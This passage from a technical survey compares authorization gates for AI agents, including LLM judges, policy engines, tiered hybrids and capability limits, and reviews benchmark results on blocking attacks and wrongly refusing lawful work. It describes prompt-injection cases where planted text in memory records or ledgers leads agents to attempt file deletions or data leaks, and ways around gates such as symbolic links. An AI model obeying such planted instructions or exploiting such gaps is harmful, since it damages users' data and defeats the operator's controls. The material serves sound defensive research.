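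This design depends on calibration. By the shop's earlier calculation, a $4 review is worthwhile if

*p* > $4 / amount,

where *p* is the probability that the refund is improper. The threshold is 0.8% for a $480 refund and 2.2% for a $180 refund. The model would therefore have to distinguish reliably between probabilities of, say, 0.5% and 1%. A good average calibration score does not establish that it can.

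According to an October 2026 post on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for PyTorch users, Microsoft's own comparison across 36 benchmarks placed Decision-1 first for accuracy, at 83.5%, but third for calibration. The same post lists it seventh of 14 models with similar cost and speed on JevBench, an independent leaderboard. Microsoft also reports that changing the input in its tests altered 1.3% of answers on average.

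Decision-1 typically takes about 85 milliseconds to respond. A guide to the *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an open-source gate with a deterministic policy engine, gives a median of 0.012 milliseconds for a single rule. The difference hardly matters for one refund but could matter for an agent that makes thousands of calls.

Microsoft (2026) released version 1.1 of Decision-1 less than six weeks after launching the original. The new version is faster, better calibrated and built on a different base model, and it may give the same request a different probability. A company that upgrades therefore has to recheck its thresholds, and it needs the old model to reproduce old decisions.

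### AuthorizationPairs: the same operation under different permissions

A useful test of a judge has to include requests it should allow, because a judge that blocks every refund also blocks every improper one. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a test, AuthorizationPairs, which keeps the operation the same and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund may be permitted while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after someone revokes it.

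The first part has 50 scenarios, each with two lawful and two forbidden versions. Three security specialists labelled all 200 versions independently. They agreed on 186 and settled the rest by discussion. Jing and colleagues then tested eight models and guardrails on 160 of the versions. Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies, made no mistakes. Three others each approved 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden requests and refused 8 to 15 of the 80 lawful ones. Qwen3Guard approved 72 of the forbidden requests because it filters harmful content, and a request for an unauthorised refund may contain none.

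The second part uses published examples for Cedar and another policy engine, OpenFGA. Models received the policy, the request and the relevant facts, and the engines' decisions served as the correct answers. The table gives the results for 1,215 requests. Where the table lists two models, both had to approve.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
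| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 648 |

Qwen3.5-27B was correct on 99.1% of the requests. Its one wrong approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. This is a strong result for a language model, but a policy engine decides the same requests exactly and in much less time, so a company that already has a formal policy and structured facts has little reason to use a model to apply that policy.

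A language model is more useful when the evidence is in ordinary prose, such as a message handing a case to a colleague. Formal rules can still help with such evidence. Jing and colleagues also encoded the first part's labels as formal expressions over facts linked to the text, and these reproduced 198 of the 200 labels. This suggests using a model to extract the facts and a policy engine to make the decision, although the model could still extract a fact wrongly.

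Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the one wrong approval but vetoed 171 lawful requests. If each needless refusal cost the shop $4 of staff time, preventing that one mistake would cost $684, more than a $480 refund. The trade-off would probably be worse in practice, because forbidden requests are usually much rarer than in this test, where they made up more than a third of requests.

A second reviewer can still be worthwhile if the first is weak. Adding Qwen3.5-27B after Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of the smaller model's 261 wrong approvals and only eight of its lawful ones. The order of two reviewers affects only the amount of work. Putting Safeguard before Qwen3.5-27B took 1,815 reviews, while the reverse order took 1,973.

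### Blocks that were format failures

In a separate experiment on the 160 written cases, Jing and colleagues asked models to return a structured review, with the policy's requirements, the findings and the supporting evidence. Across three runs, Qwen3.5-9B returned no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the cases, and Qwen3.5-27B in 48 to 50. The software could not read these answers because they were in the wrong format, not because they had been cut short, so it blocked the operation.

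These failures can look like good security. In an earlier run, none of the 80 forbidden requests got past Qwen3.5-9B, but it denied only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because its answers were unreadable. Only 10 of the 80 lawful requests succeeded. When software forced the answers into a fixed schema, every answer was readable and 71 lawful requests succeeded, while all the forbidden requests were still blocked.

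A readable answer can still be wrong or inconsistent. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a simple decision with random sampling on, it approved 57, 41 and 71 of the same 80 lawful requests in three runs. Switching from simple decisions to the fixed schema changed the number of lawful requests that succeeded by between −3 and +27. In five of six comparisons, some requests that had succeeded before the switch failed after it, even where the total rose. A company that changes its judge should therefore compare individual requests as well as totals, and record denials and unreadable answers under separate reason codes.

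### OpenAgentFlow: a hybrid with four tiers

A gate can apply fixed rules first and use a language model only for the calls that those rules leave open. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, describe a gate with four tiers:

| Tier | What it checks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit rules on scope, targets and high-impact operations | Allow, deny, rewrite or require a review |
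| 2 | Sensitive values in the call and where they came from | Allow, deny or rewrite |
| 3 | The meaning of the action, with a local check | Allow, deny, rewrite or escalate |
| 4 | Calls that remain unresolved or require a review | Allow, deny, rewrite or escalate |

For example, tier 2 can detect a phone number from the user's contacts in an outgoing email, even if a different agent writes the email. Because tier 1 can return a final "allow", an overly broad rule there lets a call skip the other three tiers, much as a `sufficient` module can in PAM.

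OpenAgentFlow made the right decision in 94.0% of 300 cases that the researchers designed. Tiers 1 and 2 alone were right in 93.3%, two cases fewer. They also wrongly blocked 7.8% of permitted actions, and the later tiers did not reduce this figure. The written rules already covered most of the cases, so few were left for the later tiers to decide.

A public benchmark of 1,220 recorded tool calls left more to the model. Chen and colleagues compared OpenAgentFlow, which used Qwen3.8-27B in tier 4, with the same model judging every call:

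| | OpenAgentFlow | The model judging every call |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls missed, of 352 | 12 | 5 |
| Safe calls stopped, of 868 | 17 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 91.5% |
| Calls the model judged | 502 | 1,220 |

Chen and colleagues credit the tiers for the higher accuracy. But the hybrid also missed seven more unsafe calls, so the better choice depends on how much each kind of mistake costs and how common unsafe calls are. On this benchmark, 29% of the calls were unsafe, while in the earlier shop example only 28 of 10,000 refund requests were improper. At the same error rates, the hybrid would miss about 0.6 more of the shop's improper refunds, costing less than $300 at $480 each. It would also avoid about 940 needless stops, saving nearly $3,800 at $4 each. The extra misses could matter much more to a company whose unsafe calls might destroy a database.

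When run with live agents on emulated Android phones, the system blocked 82.5% of attacks, a lower share than in either set of recorded cases.

### Shrinking the agent's capabilities

Accurate judgment of an agent's actions matters less if the agent can do less. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes reducing an agent's capabilities "so there is less to judge in the first place". Silverlock writes for Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, and presents the model as a design but reports no tests of it.

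Each task starts with a fixed list of permitted actions and a credential that expires when the task ends. The list includes only actions that the task's template, the person or system behind the task, and the agent service all permit. A "trust ratchet" then removes permissions when the agent reads protected data, and nothing restores them until somebody authorises a new task.

In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers each night and posts a summary. At first, it can also contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the software withholds it from the agent until every enforcement point has removed the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. The agent then reads a ledger entry with a planted instruction to send the account history to support. It tries to obey, but it no longer has permission to contact support.

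The agent can still post its summary, which might also leak data. So the software accepts only a status and some totals in a fixed format, with no free text, and posts them to one fixed channel. No model has to decide whether the summary is safe, but a badly designed format could reveal too much.

The shop could apply the same principle by giving its agent a refund tool with no destination argument. The shop's own code would always send the money to the card on file. The agent could no longer make request C. Customers whose cards had expired would have to use the shop's form, and staff would handle those refunds.

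Reducing capabilities works best when someone can list a task's needs in advance. A strict ratchet also blocks harmless work. If the finance agent finds a real discrepancy after reading the report, it can't contact support without a new task. Silverlock also leaves open how to handle an agent that several people share. If Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not, limiting the agent to what both may see makes it less useful to Alice.

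### Which rules suit which approach

| Kind of rule | Example | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| An action the task never needs | The refund agent must not choose where the money goes | Remove the tool or argument |
| A few stable limits | Refunds above $500 need approval | Fixed stages |
| Many rules that different teams change often | Each country has its own refund limits and exceptions | A policy engine |
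| A ban that must survive every later change | No refund goes to an account number from a document | Cedar, with formal analysis |
| Lists, totals or patterns in structured data | Every returned item has reached the warehouse | Rego, or ordinary code that calculates the result first |
| The meaning of free text | An email must not promise something the shop can't deliver | An LLM judge, with a person for uncertain cases |

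A company can combine these approaches within one gate. For example, a policy engine can serve as the authorisation stage, using the canonical request from intake, the labels from origin verification and the score from risk scoring. Wang and colleagues put Open Policy Agent and Cedar behind their admission checks in this way. Rego can return "escalate" directly. With Cedar, the gate can check whether the refund may run without approval and, if not, whether it may run with approval. Request B would fail the first check and pass the second, so the gate would send it to a member of staff.

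An LLM judge is safest where, like the shop's risk score, it can only make the decision stricter. It could then block an email that the fixed rules permit, but it could not release a refund that they forbid, even if planted text changed its verdict. It would still cause false denials, and the shop would have to count these separately to find out whether the judge was worth keeping.

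## What tests on agents have measured

A company choosing among these approaches would want to know how many attacks a gate stops, how much legitimate work it blocks, how long its checks take, and how often it has to ask a person. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 report some of these figures.

Part of each result follows from the gate's design. If software refuses every deletion that lacks a valid token, no such deletion will run in any number of trials, unless the software has a bug. Trials can reveal such bugs and measure what the design doesn't determine, such as how often an agent still finishes its task after a refusal.

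### Tokens the agent cannot forge

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested whether agents would delete files because a forged record in their memory contained an instruction to do so. Leong, an independent researcher, published the study in August 2026. In October, Leong revised it, withdrew several claims and asked readers not to cite the first version for its headline results.

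In one test, software outside the model required a signed token for each deletion. When the models could see the forged record, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. No deletion ran without a token, because the software was built to block any that lacked one. When the deletion was authorised, it ran in 97.5% to 98.2% of trials for the three models that had attempted the forbidden one. Leong cautions that these figures describe the models' calls and are not a test of a complete gate.

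The revised study adds such a test, with real files in a sandbox. It tested each of three models 50 times in each of nine situations, for 1,350 trials. In 750 trials, the instruction arrived in a forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record, and the gate rejected the record before it reached the model. In the other 600, the instruction reached the model. No file outside a token's permitted folder disappeared in any trial.

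The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a symbolic link, an entry that appears to be inside one folder but leads to another. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. Leong's gate followed the link first and refused them. This comparison was informative because both checks are deterministic and only one is correct.

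The gate was much less effective against harmful requests that stayed within the token's limits. In 42 trials, the software held a valid token for a folder, and the agent read planted text containing an instruction to delete something in that folder. The deletion ran in 31 trials. The planted text came in a validly signed record, so the gate had already verified its origin, but neither the signature nor the token could establish whether the user wanted the deletion.

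Authorised deletions succeeded in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the failures occurred because an output length limit cut off Claude Sonnet 5 before it finished its call. With a higher limit, 144 of 150 succeeded.

Leong lists another 473 attacks, but 440 of them never reached the gate and count as blocked only because of how the test recorded them. The other 33 exposed a bug in the freshness check, which accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because its negative age was below the maximum.

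### An open gate and a closed one

Uchibeke's company runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The Open Agent Passport, the company's gate, checks the transfers that the agent requests. The contest has five levels, and Uchibeke compares the first with the last:

| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any merchant, high limits | No capabilities, $0 limit |
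| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Calls that reached the gate | 586 | 1,911 |
| Calls the gate denied | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

The successes at level 1 outnumber the calls that reached the gate because seven of those successes occurred before the company had fully connected it.

The same gate ran at levels 1 and 5 and only the policy changed, although Uchibeke presents the fall from 74.6% to zero as the effect of deterministic enforcement. At level 1 the gate allowed 581 of 586 calls. At level 5 the agent's passport listed no capabilities, so the published algorithm had to deny every call, whether an attacker or an honest customer had prompted it. A developer could have got the same result by removing the transfer tool.

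People persuaded the model to request a transfer in 74.6% of attempts, and it resisted in 202 of 788. The zero shows that persuading the model did not change the gate's decision. Neither figure measures how well the gate separates good transfers from bad ones, because the contest did not count legitimate work. A better test would have used a policy that allowed $200 to known recipients, with some participants trying to send money elsewhere and others making ordinary payments. Participants also chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed in skill and persistence.

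The gate took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, not counting network travel time. Looking up the passport took about 20 of those milliseconds, applying the policy about 15, and signing the decision 10. Running the check on the user's machine took longer, a median of 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate Python program.

### Redpanda: fewer finished tasks, more safe ones

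Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda and tested a simplified version of the company's own gate. They did measure useful work. They wrote 71 tasks for agents that use imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests, and tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and two from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran every combination of task, model and safeguard three times, for a total of 3,621 trials.

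The main comparison was between agents that had six rules about protected data in their prompt and agents that had the same rules plus the gate. Recorded traces, not a model's judgment, determined the first four rows of this table:

| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
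| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt made agents more discreet in their answers but barely changed what they read or did. A language model that reviewed each answer had the same weakness, because it ran only after the tools had run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed in 58.6% of trials with that reviewer, compared with none under the gate, and the reviews took 930 extra model calls.

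The last two rows of the table show that the gate reduced the share of tasks fulfilled but increased the share that were safe and useful. "Fulfilled" means that the agent did what the user asked, even if the policy forbade it. "Safe and useful" means that the agent completed the allowed work by the expected route, without any of the failures above and without paraphrasing a protected fact. Out of every 100 trials with rules alone, about 79 fulfilled the task, but only 22 were also safe and useful. With the gate, about 61 fulfilled the task and 59 were safe and useful. Most of the completions that the gate prevented would have involved a leak or a forbidden change.

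The design of the tasks explains much of the drop in fulfilment. The policy required the gate to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval, and the scoring counted all 12 as unfulfilled. If the gate followed the policy, even a perfect agent could have fulfilled only 59 tasks, or 83%. Agents fulfilled 90% of the five tasks that the gate should have passed unchanged, and 71.7% of the 54 in which it should have narrowed the request or hidden part of the response. Five tasks are too few for a reliable estimate of false denials.

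Safe and useful completion rose by 36.9 percentage points in the table, but Millstone and colleagues' main estimate is 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). That estimate gives each scenario equal weight, so that scenarios tested in many variations don't dominate. By the same method, failures fell by 41.2 points rather than 57.4. A language model judged whether the work was useful. With a second judge from another company, the gain was 19.1 points.

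In the few remaining leaks, the gate correctly hid the field, but the agent inferred something about its contents. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gate, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another, the agent could search by a field it couldn't see, and it learned something about the contents by narrowing the search and watching how many records matched. Minimum group sizes or a limit on related searches might prevent the second kind of leak, but the team did not test either.

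A fault in the imitation systems, some of which returned more records than the combined filters allowed, affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Excluding those trials changed the estimated fall in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. The trials did not measure delay, and no person approved a held request.

### The Policy Compiler: rules about earlier events

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can apply rules about everything that led to a tool call. The gate keeps a graph that links each message, tool call and result to the later events that may depend on it. Before a call runs, the gate follows the graph backwards to find what the call may depend on. One rule, for example, denies an email to an outside address if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, even if different agents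 read them.

The first version of the paper reported that compliance on customer service tasks rose from 48% to 93%, with no policy violations once the gate was running. If both results are right, "compliance" must also have required something besides obeying the policy, probably completing the task correctly. The design rules out violations as long as the gate sees every call and the graph is accurate.

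A later version, which renames the system FORGE, reports task success instead. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a Gemini 3 model served simulated airline and retail customers, with the full policy in the prompt whether or not the gate was running. With the gate, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini's success on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

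Success rose most, by 31.1 percentage points, in the 33 combinations of model and airline task where the gate blocked at least one call. When FORGE refuses a call, it returns the reason, so the agent can correct the mistake and try again. This result supports returning specific reason codes to agents, which Redpanda's published gate does not do.

A test with a drug safety system gave a similar result. Its agents made 40 unapproved queries to a US database of drug labels across 15 trials without the gate and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both cases. The gate increased the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds, mainly because agents had to obtain approval after a refusal and repeat the query. The rule check itself added little delay. On airline tasks, its median time was below one millisecond with 32 agents running at once.

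The AgentDojo benchmark exposed a larger cost. Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o on its 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times for each safeguard. These are the results when the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Additional safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A language model chooses the available tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
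| FORGE with its own policy on sources | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE with the labelling policy from FIDES | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE's policy checks where each important argument came from and whether the user asked for the effect. The FIDES policy blocks every consequential call once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. FORGE's policy completes almost twice as many tasks, with a very small increase in successful attacks. Whether either policy is worth using instead of the simpler choice of tools depends on how much harm an attack could do. For an agent that only drafts messages, stopping roughly two more attacks in 100 may not justify a further 11-point drop in task completion.

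FORGE's guarantee also depends on the policy. A language model can translate written rules into FORGE's formal language, but it may omit a condition or invent one, so Palumbo and colleagues require somebody to validate the result. More generally, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and that formal policy languages cannot express them fully. Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling. If the software extracts the wrong reason from the conversation, the gate will apply the rule to a false fact.

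### Progent: a policy for each task

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for that task, rather than relying on a single fixed policy. The model may then propose changes to the list as the agent learns more. For example, if the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the agent may at first have permission only to find that email.

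*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text could lead Progent's policy-writing model to propose a harmful permission. The current version of Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that determines whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically; otherwise, it needs approval. The agent's permissions can then never grow unnoticed, although the first policy may already be too broad.

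On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, the team automatically approved every policy expansion in these tests. The solver's guarantee therefore did not affect these results, which measure how well the language model wrote policies. The remaining successful attacks on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

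In tests on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so this would be less tiring than approving every call. But the result depends on how carefully the person reviews. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve nearly every prompt, and reviewers who do the same might get results closer to those with automatic approval.

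### The measurements side by side

The paired figures in this table show results without the gate, then with it, except Uchibeke's, which compare two policies. A blank cell means the study's main comparison did not measure that quantity.

| Study and test | Attacks or failures | Lawful work completed | Delay | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone and colleagues, work-tracking tasks | 57.6% → 0.2% | 22.0% → 58.9% safe and useful | | |
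| Uchibeke, banking contest | 74.6% → 0% | | 53 ms median, without the network | |
| Leong, deletions without a token | 0–100% attempted, none ran | 97.5–98.2% of authorised deletions, for three models | | |
| Leong, sandbox | None outside the token's limits; 31 of 42 within them | 120 of 150 authorised deletions | | |
| Palumbo and colleagues, customer service | | Airline 74.7% → 81.5%; retail 86.3% → 87.4% | Below 1 ms median | |
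| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 → 7.7 s average per run | |
| Shi, He and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | | 6% of policy updates |
| Shi, He and colleagues, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change | | |

The rows do not form a ranking because the studies' test conditions differed. Even on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, attacks on an agent with no defence succeeded 39.9% of the time in the Progent study and 25.2% of the time in Palumbo and colleagues' study, so the gate in the Progent study had a larger share of attacks to stop.

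Measured failure rates can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the safeguard. In one of Leong's experiments, 29 models received a variety of planted deletion requests across 14,294 trials. On average, the models tried to delete the protected folder by name in 1.2% of trials. Counting attempts to delete a folder that contained it raised the figure to 12.9%, and counting any deletion raised it to 20.2%.

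A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1 attempted a deletion in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 1 of 126 on another. The gate's rules would produce the same decision for the same call on either version, but the number of calls the gate had to refuse would differ.

### Ordinary traffic, informed attackers and outside testers

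None of these results shows how a gate affects a company's normal work. Redpanda runs a production version of its gate, but Millstone and colleagues drew no results from it, and most of their test tasks (66 of 71) were ones where the policy should have intervened. At the refund shop's rate of 28 improper requests in 10,000, a gate that wrongly refused 1% of the proper ones would turn away about 100 customers to stop at most 28 bad refunds. To be 95% confident that a gate wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of lawful requests, a tester would need about 300 independent lawful requests with no wrong refusals. AuthorizationPairs, the test of language-model judges, includes hundreds of lawful requests, but they are not a sample of any company's daily traffic.

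The attackers in these studies also had little information about the gates. Millstone and colleagues used a language model that changed its approach after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs against agents with rules alone and in 0.9% with the gate. But it did not have the policy and could not probe the software that translates requests for the gate. Participants in Uchibeke's contest could not read the policy either. Shi, He and colleagues did test an adaptive attack that exploited users' mistakes, and Progent still reduced its success substantially.

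Adaptive attacks have been much more successful against other kinds of defence. Palumbo and colleagues cite an evaluation in which such attacks got past all 12 published defences tested, with success rates above 90%. Persuasion cannot change the result of a deterministic rule, so an informed attacker would look for a harmful action that the policy permits, a route around the gate, or a request that the gate and the tool interpret differently. Leong's symbolic links and in-scope deletions are simple examples.

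All five teams tested gates they had designed, and two of the teams work for companies that sell them. Leong has no such commercial interest, but released no code or data with the revised study, and nobody else has replicated it. Palumbo and colleagues came closest to an independent check when they tested the FIDES labelling policy. They confirmed that it gives strong protection but leaves many tasks unfinished, though they applied it to AgentDojo's standard agent without the FIDES planner.
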